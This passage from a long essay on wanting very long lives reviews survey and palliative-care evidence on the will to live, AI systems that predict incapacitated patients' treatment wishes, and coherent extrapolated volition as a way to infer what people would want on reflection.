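Many objections are about society. Two-thirds of Pew's respondents thought that longer lives would strain natural resources, and the same proportion thought that only wealthy people would get the treatments. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, about two-thirds were still concerned that only the extremely wealthy would have access (McKeever, 2026, *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*). *Awareness, knowledge, and motivations about lifespan, healthspan, and Healthy Longevity Medicine* (Wang, Szücs and colleagues, 2025) cites an international survey in which two-thirds believed that longevity science could increase inequality.

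Few people in Pew's survey thought that life-extending treatments would be bad for society but still wanted them for themselves, although the two views are compatible. Among those who thought the treatments would be bad for society, 83 percent did not want them, while 71 percent of those who thought they would be good for society did. This correlation may arise because people refuse the treatments out of principle, or because they dislike the idea of a longer life and then find social reasons against it.

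People view longer lives more favorably when a question removes the worry about crowding. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes a survey that asked 198 British people to choose between possible future populations. Sixty-nine percent preferred 2 million people who live 100 years to 64 million who live 75, although the smaller population would have only a twenty-fourth as many years of life in total. Respondents' preference for longer lives over more people began to weaken at 150 years.

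Belief in an afterlife was only weakly related to wanting the treatments in Pew's survey. 39 percent of believers wanted them, compared with 37 percent of those who did not believe in one. Among white evangelical Protestants, however, only 22 percent of those who attended services every week wanted the treatments, compared with 40 percent of those who went less often. Of all respondents, 58 percent agreed that the treatments would be "fundamentally unnatural", which might be an objection to very long lives or only to using medicine to achieve them.

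### What people do

People can say they want a long life without giving anything up for it. In the survey McKeever described, Americans chose what they would give up if a safe treatment added ten healthy years to their lives. A third would give up alcohol, 15 percent their favorite food and 9 percent their relationship, while nearly a fifth would give up nothing. These are only stated preferences, but they show that there are things many people would not give up for an extra decade, even if they would welcome it.

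Rosenthal and colleagues also asked whether people would take existing drugs, such as the diabetes medicine metformin, to improve their health. About a third were willing, but those who wanted longer lives were no more willing than the rest. Willingness depended most on whether people thought the drugs would work. The researchers described the drugs as improving health and did not mention a longer life, so this is a weak test of how strongly people want to live longer.

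Cryonics is a more direct test, because its customers hope for a second life that might last much longer than the first. Companies have frozen several hundred people since 1967, and a few thousand more have signed up. If the YouGov poll is roughly right, some 50 million American adults want to live forever, but fewer than one in several thousand of them has arranged to be frozen.

The price of being frozen explains some of this difference. It ranges from around $30,000 to more than $200,000, although many customers spread the cost by buying life insurance. Doubt that freezing will work probably explains more. Someone who gives it a 1 percent chance would in effect be paying at least $3 million per successful revival. They could want very much to live for a thousand years and still prefer to spend the money on something else.

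Surveys about other forms of life extension also find that people who think it is plausible tend to support it. In *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span*, supporters of life extension rated its likelihood at about 90 on average, while students and online workers rated it at 40 and 45. In Canada, 59 percent of 1,231 adults in a national online survey wanted to live to 120 if science made it possible. According to the political scientist Nick Dragojlovic, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Support for Radical Life Extension in Canadian Public Survey* (2013), the best predictors of support were general attitudes to science and how plausible people found such long lives. In CARP's *Life Extension Poll Report* (2013), older Canadians, whose average age was 70, were more skeptical than Americans in their answers to Pew's questions. People may also find life extension plausible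 because they want it.

Cryonics also differs from the pills that pollsters offer. Customers have to die first, and if the procedure works they may wake among strangers, in a world they don't understand. Someone could refuse cryonics for that reason and still gladly accept Marta's birthday treatment. The small number of customers is therefore poor evidence that people are insincere when they say they want to live for centuries. A learner could infer little about that wish from cryonics purchases, even though no other purchase seems to express it.

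### Considered refusals and hasty ones

Should an AI system take people at their word when they refuse a very long life? In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Hornsey suggests that his respondents may have been "rational actors" with accurate intuitions about how to live well. They also typically wanted only 70 to 80 percent of the greatest possible happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem. If they had limited their lifespans only because they were resigned to dying, we wouldn't expect them to limit their pleasure too.

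The answers about health weaken this argument. People can have reasons to want some sadness in life, but it is hard to see why anyone would choose to be only 80 percent healthy. *Too healthy for your own good?*, by a life extension advocate, asks whether anyone has ever thought it was time to get sick because they were too healthy. Respondents may have used the scale to express a general modesty, without considering what each answer would mean. *Too healthy for your own good?* also suggests that people refused longer lives because they imagined being the only one to get the pill, a possibility that Hornsey's wording did not rule out.

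Donner's results are better evidence of misunderstanding. Of the people who chose 85 when they could keep only their mind or body young, 70.1 percent chose 120 or longer when they could keep both young. Their first answer was reasonable under those conditions, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a general preference for dying at 85. It is harder to explain in this way the 20 percent who still chose 85 when they could keep both young, or most of the respondents in Singapore.

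Those people may have thought about it carefully, or they may have picked an age that sounded normal. Pew's median of 90 was only a little above life expectancy. People might choose such an age because they adjust their wishes to what they think they can get, or because they know how long a human life takes to feel complete. A pollster could help separate these explanations by asking people who decline extra years whether they would also give up years they already expected, for example by dying at 90 in a world where everyone else lived to 200 in good health.

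Cicirelli asked his respondents to imagine living forever in good health, and most could name goals, such as returning to teaching, traveling or helping people in poor countries. One man planned to keep working at his factory job. Those who were strongly against living forever named much the same kinds of goals as those in favor, so they evidently weren't refusing for lack of things to do. But having goals for the next few decades doesn't show that people could fill an eternity.

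### The questions nobody has asked

None of the surveys described here asked the same people both whether they would want each further year as it came and which complete life they would prefer now. Pew came closest, but its open question and its offer of treatments both concern how long a person wants to live. Cicirelli asked people what they would do if they had six months, ten years, 150 years or forever, but not whether they wanted that time.

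A simple survey could ask Marta to imagine being healthy at 90, 120, 300 and 1,000, and ask at each age whether she would accept another year. It could then ask her to choose between complete lives of those lengths, with and without the right to stop. If she accepted every extra year but preferred a life of 120 years to one of 1,000, she would have Moore's combination of attitudes. If she refused another year at 300, she would have rejected the step premise.

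Such a survey would at least show whether most people who refuse to live forever would also refuse some particular next year. But Marta would have to guess what she would want at 300, and her guess might be no better than a child's idea of retirement. Most healthy respondents never expect to face the choice they are asked about, whereas some seriously ill patients have to decide whether a few more weeks of life are worth the treatment.

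## Patients near the end of life, and software that predicts their wishes

Harry had wanted another day on each of about 4,000 days, but he was young and well on all of them. Patients in palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering in serious illness, are a harder test of the step premise. Researchers have asked such patients how much they want to live, then asked them again a few hours or a day later.

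### The will to live in the last weeks

*Will to live in the terminally ill* (Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues, 1999) followed 168 cancer patients in a palliative care unit in Winnipeg, Canada. Twice a day, each patient rated their will to live by marking a point on a 100-millimeter line, and did the same for pain, anxiety, breathlessness and other symptoms.

The ratings usually changed little, with a median change under 10 millimeters over both 12 hours and 30 days. But patients' largest changes averaged 33 millimeters over 12 hours and 68 millimeters over 30 days. Depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general well-being best predicted the will to live, and their relative importance shifted over time.

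According to Psychiatric News, Chochinov and Tataryn later sorted these patients by the course of their will to live during their stay, which lasted 22 days on average. In *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases*, Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025) did the same for 107 patients in Portugal and Spain, asking each for one rating a day for 30 days.

| Will to live | Winnipeg | Portugal and Spain |
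|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 58% | 54% |
| Moderate throughout | 11% | 17% |
| Low throughout | 3% | 4% |
| Fell | 18% | 22% |
| Rose | 10% | 3% |

In both studies, more than half the patients had a strong will to live throughout. Approaching death doesn't by itself end the wish for more time, which is a point in Harry's favor. But about one patient in five lost some of their will to live within a few weeks.

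These ratings measure how strong a wish is, and patients did not have to make a choice. Someone who marks the line at 30 may still want to wake up tomorrow, so the ratings don't show how many patients would have refused another day. The categories also hide the swings that Chochinov and colleagues found, because Julião and colleagues fitted a straight line to each patient's ratings. A patient whose will to live collapsed in the second week and recovered in the third could count as steady.

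The patients in Winnipeg whose will to live rose had arrived with the worst nausea, and Chochinov and Tataryn thought relieving nausea might help people want to live again. Nagel's weekly choice ends the first time someone chooses to die, so a patient who chose death in a bad week could miss such a recovery. Software that predicted a patient's wishes from a single answer, given on the worst evening of the month, would be wrong about most of the other evenings.

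### Older people who wish to die

Few older people in the general population say they wish to die. Hartog, Zomers and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence and characteristics of older adults with a persistent death wish*, surveyed 21,294 Dutch people aged 55 and over. Of these, 267 (1.25 percent) had wished to die for at least a year without being severely ill. The researchers left out anyone who reported very poor health or showed signs of severe depression.

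Dutch politicians had been debating what to do about people who feel that their lives are "completed". Few of the 267 fit the usual public picture of such people, which was of healthy people over 75 who had looked back on their lives and calmly decided that they had had enough. Seventy-nine percent were under 75, and as a group they had considerable health problems. About half lived alone, compared with a quarter of other respondents, and nearly one in five said they had felt this way all their lives. Only 36 people in the whole survey, or 0.17 percent, described a wish to actually end their lives.

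Of the 267, 49.1 percent also said they found life worthwhile at the moment, so it is hard to say whether they are counterexamples to the step premise. A person can wish to be dead and find life worthwhile on the same day, and a yes-or-no question about tomorrow would capture only one of these attitudes.

Estimates of how many people wish for death are higher when researchers include people who are ill. *Understanding death wishes in later life* (Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen, 2026) reports that estimates cluster around 3 to 4 percent for the older population and around 8 percent for particular groups of patients. In one study of 200 terminally ill people, 44.5 percent occasionally wished for death and 8.5 percent had a serious wish for it.

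Many wishes to die pass. Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen describe a study of 1,794 older Dutch people in which 18.7 percent had wished to die at some time in their lives, but only 2.2 percent had in the past week. TILDA, a long-running study of aging in Ireland, likewise concluded that the wish to die in later life is often transient. It also linked this wish closely to loneliness and social isolation, which other people can help reduce.

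The step premise is therefore false as a universal claim, since it fails at some point for a substantial minority of people. As a forecast about tomorrow, it is right for nearly all older people and probably for most dying people. The wish for more time usually weakens because of illness, distress or isolation, so it might last longer than past records suggest if people were healthier and less lonely in old age.

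Some evidence suggests that some people wish to die for a reason closer to the one Williams had in mind. Among 1,784 people aged 60 and over whose doctors had referred them for specialist mental health care, those who considered their lives completed were more likely to wish to die, even after researchers adjusted for age and severity of illness. Nobody can tell from people aged 60 or 90 whether this reason would become common at age 300.

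### Whether people see it coming

A person might know in advance when they will have had enough. Lang, Baltes and Wagner (2007), in *Desired lifetime and end-of-life desires across adulthood from 20 to 90*, asked Germans how long they wanted to live, and the answer was around 85 at almost every age. In the American surveys, by contrast, older people named higher ages. Skirbekk (2021), in *Preferred life expectancy and the association with hypothetical adverse life scenarios*, found that 825 Norwegians aged 60 and over wanted to reach 91.4 on average, with higher answers at older ages, a pattern more like the American one. All these surveys compared different people, so they can't show whether anyone's answer changes with age.

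People expect their wishes to depend on their circumstances. Skirbekk's respondents wanted shorter lives when they imagined having dementia or chronic pain. Lawton, Moss and colleagues (1999) asked 600 people aged 70 and over how many more years they would want under each of ten health conditions. They also measured how much each person valued their present life. Under eight of the ten conditions, people who valued their lives more wanted more years, even after the researchers allowed for their actual health, quality of life and mental health. Two people with the same illness may therefore differ greatly in how long they want to live, and their medical records may not show this difference.

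Lawton and colleagues interviewed people about conditions that many of them had never had. To test such guesses, researchers would have to interview the same people again once they were ill. Studies of treatment preferences come closest to this, but they measure something slightly different, because a patient who refuses a ventilator may still very much want another day without one.

Two reviews of these studies reach opposite conclusions. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70 percent of preferences stayed the same in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. Preferences to go without a treatment were generally more stable than preferences to have one. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of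 those studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once.

Part of the disagreement comes from how many times researchers interviewed each patient. Among the better studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, the share of patients who changed their minds was about seven percentage points higher for each additional interview. Suppose that two studies have identical patients, who each have a 10 percent chance of changing their answer between interviews. A study with two interviews will find that 90 percent of them are stable, but a study with seven will find that only 53 percent are, since 0.9 to the power of 6 is 0.53.

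Patients' mood, recent hospital stays and understanding of their prognosis all contributed to these changes. Murali and colleagues also point to projection bias, people's tendency to assume they will keep wanting what they want now. They recommend that doctors rely less on preferences patients recorded earlier and prepare patients and families to make decisions when they are needed.

Some very frail people accept treatment even though living longer is not a priority for them. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports on 82 frail people, with a median age of 84, who rated the importance of various aims up to three times in six months. Between 68 and 89 percent rated each of five aims as important, among them comfort, independence and support for the people close to them, but only 32 to 43 percent rated extending life as important. People who don't prioritize living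 longer may, like Josef with his blood pressure tablets, take their medicine for comfort or independence.

Priorities may also shift during an illness. In *Treatment goals and changes over time in older patients with non-curable cancer*, extending life was the most important goal for 7 of 15 patients in the early phase of their disease, but for only 3 of 14 in the late phase. The two groups were very small and made up of different patients.

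### The people missing from the samples

The patients who answered these questions were not typical of dying patients. Only 168 of the 585 people admitted to the Winnipeg unit took part, because the others were too ill, were confused or did not agree to participate. In Portugal and Spain, 35 of the 155 eligible patients declined because their condition was getting worse, and the researchers stopped collecting ratings from anyone who deteriorated later. Because breathlessness and poor well-being are associated with a weaker will to live, the studies probably missed many of the patients whose will was weakest.

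Samples also lose people who die. According to Psychiatric News, the Winnipeg patients with a persistently low will to live survived an average of 28 days after admission, compared with 190 days for those with a moderate will to live. Chochinov urged extreme caution about these figures because he and Tataryn had not set out to study survival, and the low group contained only five people.

If the difference were real, any survey of living patients would undercount those with a low will to live. Suppose that ten of every hundred new patients have a low will to live and survive for 28 days, while the other ninety survive for 190 days. On an average day, the first group would make up only 1.6 percent of living patients, although it made up 10 percent of admissions.

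The very old are the most heavily selected group. In *To Live or Die*, a study of people aged 100 and over, half of those unwilling to live longer were often or always in pain, compared with 23 percent of those who wanted to live longer. Of the unwilling, 87.5 percent had no friend to confide in, compared with 43 percent of the others. But the study couldn't include anyone who lost the wish to live at 85 and died at 86. An AI system that learned from the daily choices of living people would have the same problem, because it would have the fewest days of data from people whose wish for another day ended early.

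### Predicting the wishes of a patient who cannot answer

Doctors often need to know whether patients who can no longer speak for themselves would want to be kept alive. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Doctors resuscitated her, but the lack of oxygen had severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, awake at times but with no sign of awareness, and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

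S had lived for about 9,500 days and had presumably wanted another on nearly all of them. That record is almost no help to her family, because she was conscious on those days and the doctors are asking about days when she would be unconscious. The inference from past days fails here because her condition has changed, even without extending it centuries ahead.

In many countries, the law calls for relatives to make a substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would choose if able. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model to help. Researchers would ask many people what treatment they would want in various situations, and the model would predict a patient's wishes from the answers of similar people. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* lists the characteristics the model would use, including age, gender, education, marital status and religion.

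Earp and colleagues want to make the prediction personal. They would take a large language model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller body of text, in this case text by or about the patient. This could include:

- emails, blog posts and social media posts
- medical records, including earlier treatment decisions, and transcripts of conversations with doctors
- answers to questionnaires about hypothetical treatments
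- choices in games that make people trade one value off against another
- what relatives and friends say about the patient's wishes

Developers could give the medical material more influence by training the model on it more times. The system would then estimate which treatment the patient would choose, how they would want others to make the decision, and how strong and certain those preferences are.

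### Relatives and software compared

A predictor would not have to be very accurate to compete with relatives. Earp and colleagues write that when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, relatives predict a patient's wishes only slightly better than chance, even under ideal research conditions. That may be too harsh, since a 2006 review they cite, by David Shalowitz and colleagues, found that surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. But surrogates were still wrong in nearly a third of cases.

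*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by a group that included the ethicists Starke and Jox, was the first published test of a predictor built with machine learning. It used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European study of aging. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that the predictor was right up to 70.6 percent of the time. This is about as accurate as relatives' predictions or slightly better. Starke and Jox had earlier criticized the personalized proposal and doubted that language models would soon be reliable enough for it.

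An accuracy of around 70 percent may be less impressive than it sounds. If seven in ten people would refuse a treatment, a program that answered "refuse" for everyone would score 70 percent, unless the measure gave both answers equal weight. The Swiss predictor used machine-learning methods other than language models, so its result doesn't show how well a language model trained on someone's emails would do. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues were still working on a detailed prototype of their own.

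They are encouraged by a study that personalized a language model with interviews. The model predicted people's attitudes and values about 85 percent as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This is good evidence that a model can learn a lot about someone from what they say about themselves. But a predicted survey answer is easier to check than a predicted decision about life support.

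S can't tell anyone whether a prediction about her was correct, so researchers test predictors on people who can still answer. They compare the predictions with what these people say they would want in hypothetical situations. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are close to losing the capacity to decide, and asking them again if they recover it. Until someone does this, a high score on these tests shows mainly that a program can predict what healthy people say about being ill.

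Patients' changes of mind also limit how accurate such software can be. Suppose a program had a perfect record of what every patient wanted two years ago, and a quarter of them now want something else. Predictions based on that record would be right for 75 percent of the patients. To do better, the program would have to predict the changes. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises this problem and replies that human surrogates face it as well. That is a fair defense of using software alongside relatives, but it gives no reason to trust either to predict a patient's wishes very far into the future.

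### Objections to the predictor

Doctors must respect a patient's refusal of a ventilator because it is the patient's own decision. A prediction that the patient would refuse does not have that authority, even if it is correct. Some people might also object to a program inferring their wishes from sources such as their social media posts. Earp and colleagues reply that people should be able to decide in advance whether to have a predictor and which sources it may use. They see the predictor as an aid to relatives and doctors, who would still make the decision. They take no position on what to do about patients who never agreed to one.

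Other ethicists have suggested that the system could draft an advance directive, a document that records which treatments a person would accept, while the person can still correct and approve it. This would turn the prediction into something closer to consent and expose mistakes before they did harm. It would help only those who got around to it, though. Many of Lang's German respondents felt strongly about controlling when and how they died, but only 11 percent had completed a living will.

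The use of group data has drawn the most criticism. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains that critics of the original model thought decisions about a patient should reflect that patient's own values, not correlations with race, age or income. Training on the patient's own words is meant to solve this. But Starke and Jox pointed out that a fine-tuned model could still fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem that developers can test for and fix. It would be hardest to fix for someone like S if she had never written about illness, because the model would have little else to use. The objection to group data would then apply to the personalized version too.

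Some critics also say that a program cannot understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives don't always understand them either, and that a model could at least provide evidence. In their example, the model's output includes a 1990 email from a man called John to a friend, about the friend's father, who could no longer communicate because of a stroke. John added that he would not want doctors to prolong his life in that condition. John's family can read the email and judge how much it matters. It would be useful to them even if the model had based its prediction on something else.

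Cases where a person's earlier and present wishes conflict are harder to deal with. The predictor is meant to estimate what patients wanted when they could last decide for themselves. Ruth, a hypothetical retired teacher, wrote at seventy that she would refuse antibiotics if she ever had severe dementia. At eighty she has severe dementia, but she enjoys music and looks forward to lunch. When she catches pneumonia, a predictor could report her earlier wish with perfect accuracy, and her doctors would still not know whether to follow it.

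Much depends on why she wrote it. If she expected to be miserable, she made a mistake about her future, of the kind projection bias causes, and her wish no longer has a basis. If she thought that living without her memories would be undignified however pleasant it was, her being content now doesn't show that she was wrong. Earp and colleagues say that doctors should ask patients like Ruth about their current attitudes, both as clues to their earlier wishes and because they may matter in their own right. They leave open how to weigh the two. If Marta says at seventy that a hundred years would be enough and at ninety-nine accepts another treatment, her wishes conflict in the same way, but she can still explain herself.

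Rzepiński and colleagues object that the predictor relies on induction by analogy, which is logically invalid, and so can never establish with certainty what a patient wants. Earp and colleagues rightly reply that hardly any medical decision rests on certainty and that relatives can't provide it either. Enumerative induction is a good basis for a decision that doctors have to make anyway, as long as the new case resembles the old ones. But the resemblance is much closer for some of the predictions such a system might make than for others.

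### Predictions near the evidence and far from it

Suppose S had filled in a questionnaire the previous year and said she would refuse artificial feeding if she were in a persistent vegetative state. A prediction that she would refuse it now would stay very close to the evidence, because it assumes only that she had not changed her mind since. The reviews of treatment preferences give a rough idea of how often people do. John's email is further from the decision his family might face, because a brain injury is not a stroke and people write things to comfort their friends. But the email contains a reason that would apply to any condition that left him unable to communicate.

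Shopping and browsing histories, which Earp and colleagues would also allow, are even further removed from decisions about treatment. Language models can predict which films a person will like from a few earlier ratings, but Earp and colleagues call it "no small leap" from there to decisions about life and death. A system could learn from S's purchases that she was thrifty or loved hiking, but it would still have to guess from this what she thought about living without awareness.

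Even this guess could draw on other patients, because many people have been hospitalized in S's condition and many more have said what they would want if they were. De Font-Reaulx mentions the personalized predictor as a promising use of statistical methods, but points out that such methods must fail where nothing similar has happened before. A system could compare Marta at eighty-five with thousands of people her age who had to decide about an operation, but it would have no one to compare her with at three hundred, because nobody has lived that long.

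Some predictions about Marta at three hundred would be better than wild guesses, though. De Font-Reaulx notes that people can reliably tell that others would not want an unprecedented catastrophe, because it would destroy things they are known to care about. Similarly, a system could be fairly confident that Marta at three hundred would not want to be in pain or lose her friends, since she has always minded both. But whether she would want to reach three hundred and one depends on what she still cared about by then, and nothing she has done at eighty-five settles that.

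## Coherent extrapolated volition and what people would want on reflection

A patient preference predictor estimates what someone would have said before she fell ill. A more ambitious system could estimate what she would say if she knew far more and had thought far longer. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a superintelligent AI do this for all of humanity and act on the wishes that people turned out to share.

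Yudkowsky explains "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A, but it is in box B. He decides to take box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A helper who knew this and handed him box A would be doing what he asked without helping him.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what people would wish for after four changes. They would know more, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes. They would think faster and better. Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana with ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. They would be more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is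 hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Finally, people would have grown up farther together, so the AI would have to model how they influence each other as well as how each would think alone.

Yudkowsky intended CEV as a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could then revise or replace. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article, describes CEV as the ideal goal for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets. The article advises against trying CEV with the first advanced AI anyone builds.

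Yudkowsky discouraged speculation about what CEV would produce. Anyone who wanted to argue about it on the SL4 mailing list had to donate $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a permanent pass. He did, however, describe aging and dying as one of the background rules of present life, and as the opposite of what he would prefer. His own preference doesn't show what everyone would want on reflection.

### Distance, spread, muddle and coherence

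Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as they are now. Fred's wish for box B is a short distance away, because he would agree as soon as someone explained it. A medium-distance volition would seem obvious to him only after long education and argument, and he would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. "Spread" is uncertainty about what the person would want on reflection. Marta's volition has a wide spread if she might end up wanting either a hundred years or a thousand, depending on details the AI cannot predict.

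"Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Marta's yearly acceptances and her "no" need not be muddled, since a person can consistently hold both attitudes, as Moore showed. She would be muddled if she would equally resent dying at a hundred and living past it.

Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, with little muddle or spread and no strong opposition. It is not a majority vote, and Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. If most people mildly disliked the idea of anyone living to 500, but a tenth of the population badly wanted to live that long, the majority might not get its way.

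Where people's wishes do not cohere, the AI should leave matters alone. Arbital gives the example that people could agree that they do not want a rogue AI to kill them without agreeing on pizza toppings. Similarly, people might agree on reflection that nobody should die against their will, but not on how long a life should be. But the two cases are not quite alike, because if the AI leaves aging alone, nearly everyone will die before the age of 100.

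Yudkowsky also suggested that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. An 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, might be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to make them fill their lives with cheesecake. Similarly, a shaky prediction that Marta would want a thousand years could justify keeping the clinic open, but not making her use it. Before he finished the essay, he had begun to doubt that such rules belonged in the AI's initial design, because they might make the design too hard to improve.

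### What reflection might do to Marta's "no"

More knowledge could lead Marta to withdraw her "no". Many people who refuse very long lives in surveys worry about frailty or loneliness, and she may too, even though the clinic keeps her healthy. If she learned that she would be as healthy at three hundred as at eighty-five, with her granddaughter still around, she might realize that she had never objected to the length itself. But she could also learn something that put her off the treatment, such as that people who reach three hundred remember almost nothing of their first century, or that all her closest friends plan to stop at a hundred.

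If she thought harder, she would see that accepting one more year often enough leads to the life she says she doesn't want. She could then decide that "a hundred or so" was a careless guess, or choose a birthday on which to stop. Consistency alone doesn't favor either. She might also keep both attitudes and expect to go on accepting years that add up to a life she would not have chosen.

If Marta were more the person she wishes she were, she might also want either a shorter or a longer life. If she keeps taking the treatment because she is afraid of death, and wishes she weren't afraid, a braver Marta might stop at a hundred, much as a less hateful Fred would spare Steve. But she may also wish she were more curious and more patient with new people, and that Marta might want several more centuries. If she has both wishes, the result depends on how far the AI takes each change.

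Reflection would change the people around her too. One of the most common reasons for refusing a long life is the prospect of outliving one's friends. If her friends would all decide to keep living, she would have company for the next century and that reason would disappear, but it would become much stronger if they would all decide to stop.

### The order of the arguments

Even if Marta eventually considered every relevant argument, her conclusion could depend on which she heard first. Suppose she starts undecided, at 0 on a scale where positive numbers favor living a thousand years and negative numbers favor a hundred. If she heard it while undecided, Yudkowsky's challenge to name the age at which life turns bad would move her up by 4, and Scheffler's argument that people value things partly because their time is short would move her down by 4. But she gives only half weight to arguments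 against the side she is already on, so she would end at +2 if she heard Yudkowsky's argument first and at −2 if she heard Scheffler's first.

The order in which she hears the two arguments changes which lifespan she prefers. If she hears Yudkowsky's first, her score rises to 4, then falls by 2 and ends at 2, in favor of a thousand years. If she hears Scheffler's first, her score falls to −4, then rises by 2 and ends at −2, in favor of a hundred.

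Marta's bias is a fault in her reasoning, and an AI could try to correct it. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would reach the same probabilities whatever order the evidence came in, because it multiplies its odds by the strength of each piece of evidence, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Reasoning this way would settle disputes about facts, such as whether she would be healthy at three hundred.

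It wouldn't necessarily help with changes in what Marta values. Those could depend on which argument she heard first, even if she made no mistake. If she heard Yudkowsky's first, she might plant a forest that takes four centuries to mature, and so have a new reason to live by the time she came across Scheffler's. If she heard Scheffler's first, she might spend the years before hearing Yudkowsky's finishing what she had started, and grow attached to the idea of a completed life.

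In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) describes a similar problem. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows that it would convert her has to decide whether reading it should be part of her reflection. Before reading it, the change would seem to her like brainwashing, but afterward she would see it as insight. She can predict the change, but she can't tell from that which description is right.

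Yudkowsky would treat disagreement between possible Martas as "spread". Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders, but an AI could sample some of those orders. If 97 percent of the sampled orders led Marta to want the longer life, the AI would have a fairly clear answer. If 55 percent did, she would have no settled reflective preference, and Yudkowsky would want the AI to leave her options open.

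The order of the AI's changes also matters. Yudkowsky would have it ask whether Fred wants a particular desire to count before it asks what Fred's volition is. If the AI removes Marta's fear of death because she dislikes being afraid, and then asks how long she wants to live, she may say a hundred years. If it first tells her that this fear keeps her going to the clinic, she may decide to keep the fear. Yudkowsky would allow the AI to try two orders of evaluation in search of a coherent result. If neither worked, it should give up, because he thinks an AI should never force an answer from a method that has failed.

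### Predicting her judgment or deducing it

Suppose an AI has established that Marta prefers every life to one that is a week shorter. It could apply the repaired version of Nagel's argument and deduce that, if her preferences are transitive, she prefers a thousand years to a hundred. Or it could predict what she would say after seeing the argument and thinking it over. She might accept the conclusion, or she might find it unacceptable and decide that some of her weekly comparisons were wrong.

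Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) requires only a prediction of what a person would want on reflection. When a reader asked how to extrapolate a volition, Yudkowsky described an idealized version of giving someone new knowledge, having them think for a year, and seeing what their opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. He wanted the result to be a question of fact that an AI could estimate like any other. A valid argument affects the result only by changing what the person would think. Harry's induction could therefore justify attributing a wish for endless life to Marta only if she would accept the induction on reflection.

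Yudkowsky's principles seemed to commit him to accepting every deal in the Lifespan Dilemma, but he did not embrace that conclusion and said he was confused. An AI that deduced his wishes from his principles would have taken the deals on his behalf, which could have killed him, whereas one that predicted his reaction would have held off.

Prediction also works for people whose preferences are inconsistent. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI can't deduce a favorite from these preferences, but it could offer the topping they would choose from all three, or predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. If their request would depend heavily on how someone explained the problem, Arbital suggests that the AI fall back on simpler help, such as letting them choose their own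 toppings.

Predicting what people would want on reflection requires evidence about how they change their minds. Researchers have watched patients reconsider life support over months, but nobody has watched a fully informed person think for fifty years about whether to live to a thousand. Yudkowsky imagined that the AI would have a detailed model of each person's mind. With a less detailed model, it would have to infer the results of deep reflection from those of ordinary reflection, which is another enumerative induction that goes far beyond the observed cases.

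### Ideal advisers

Philosophers had similar ideas long before anyone applied them to AI. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's future good as what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to them. In 1986 Peter Railton defined a person's good as what the person "would want himself to want" if he were fully informed about himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning.

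Railton's wording avoids a problem that crazy88 and a co-author explain in a LessWrong post on ideal advisers and CEV. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts. A fully informed version of them already knows and so has no desire to look it up, but could still advise the ordinary version to do so. Marta's adviser would be a version of herself who knew what every available length of life would be like.

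Crazy88 and the co-author point out that these theories define what is good for a person, whereas CEV is a way for an AI to find out what that is. A definition has to give the right answer in every case, but a method can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. They then ask how far CEV can escape four objections that the philosopher David Sobel published in 1994.

Sobel first objects that a person has many possible advisers, because their outlook changes over time. An ideal version of Marta at seventy might recommend that she stop living at a hundred, while an ideal version at four hundred might recommend that she go on. Picking one would be arbitrary, and combining their advice would require a way to weigh one against another.

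His next two objections concern experience. Sobel thinks that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. An adviser would therefore have to live each life, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser insane. To compare a hundred years with a thousand, Marta's adviser would have to live at least 1,100 years and then judge the short life with the long one in mind.

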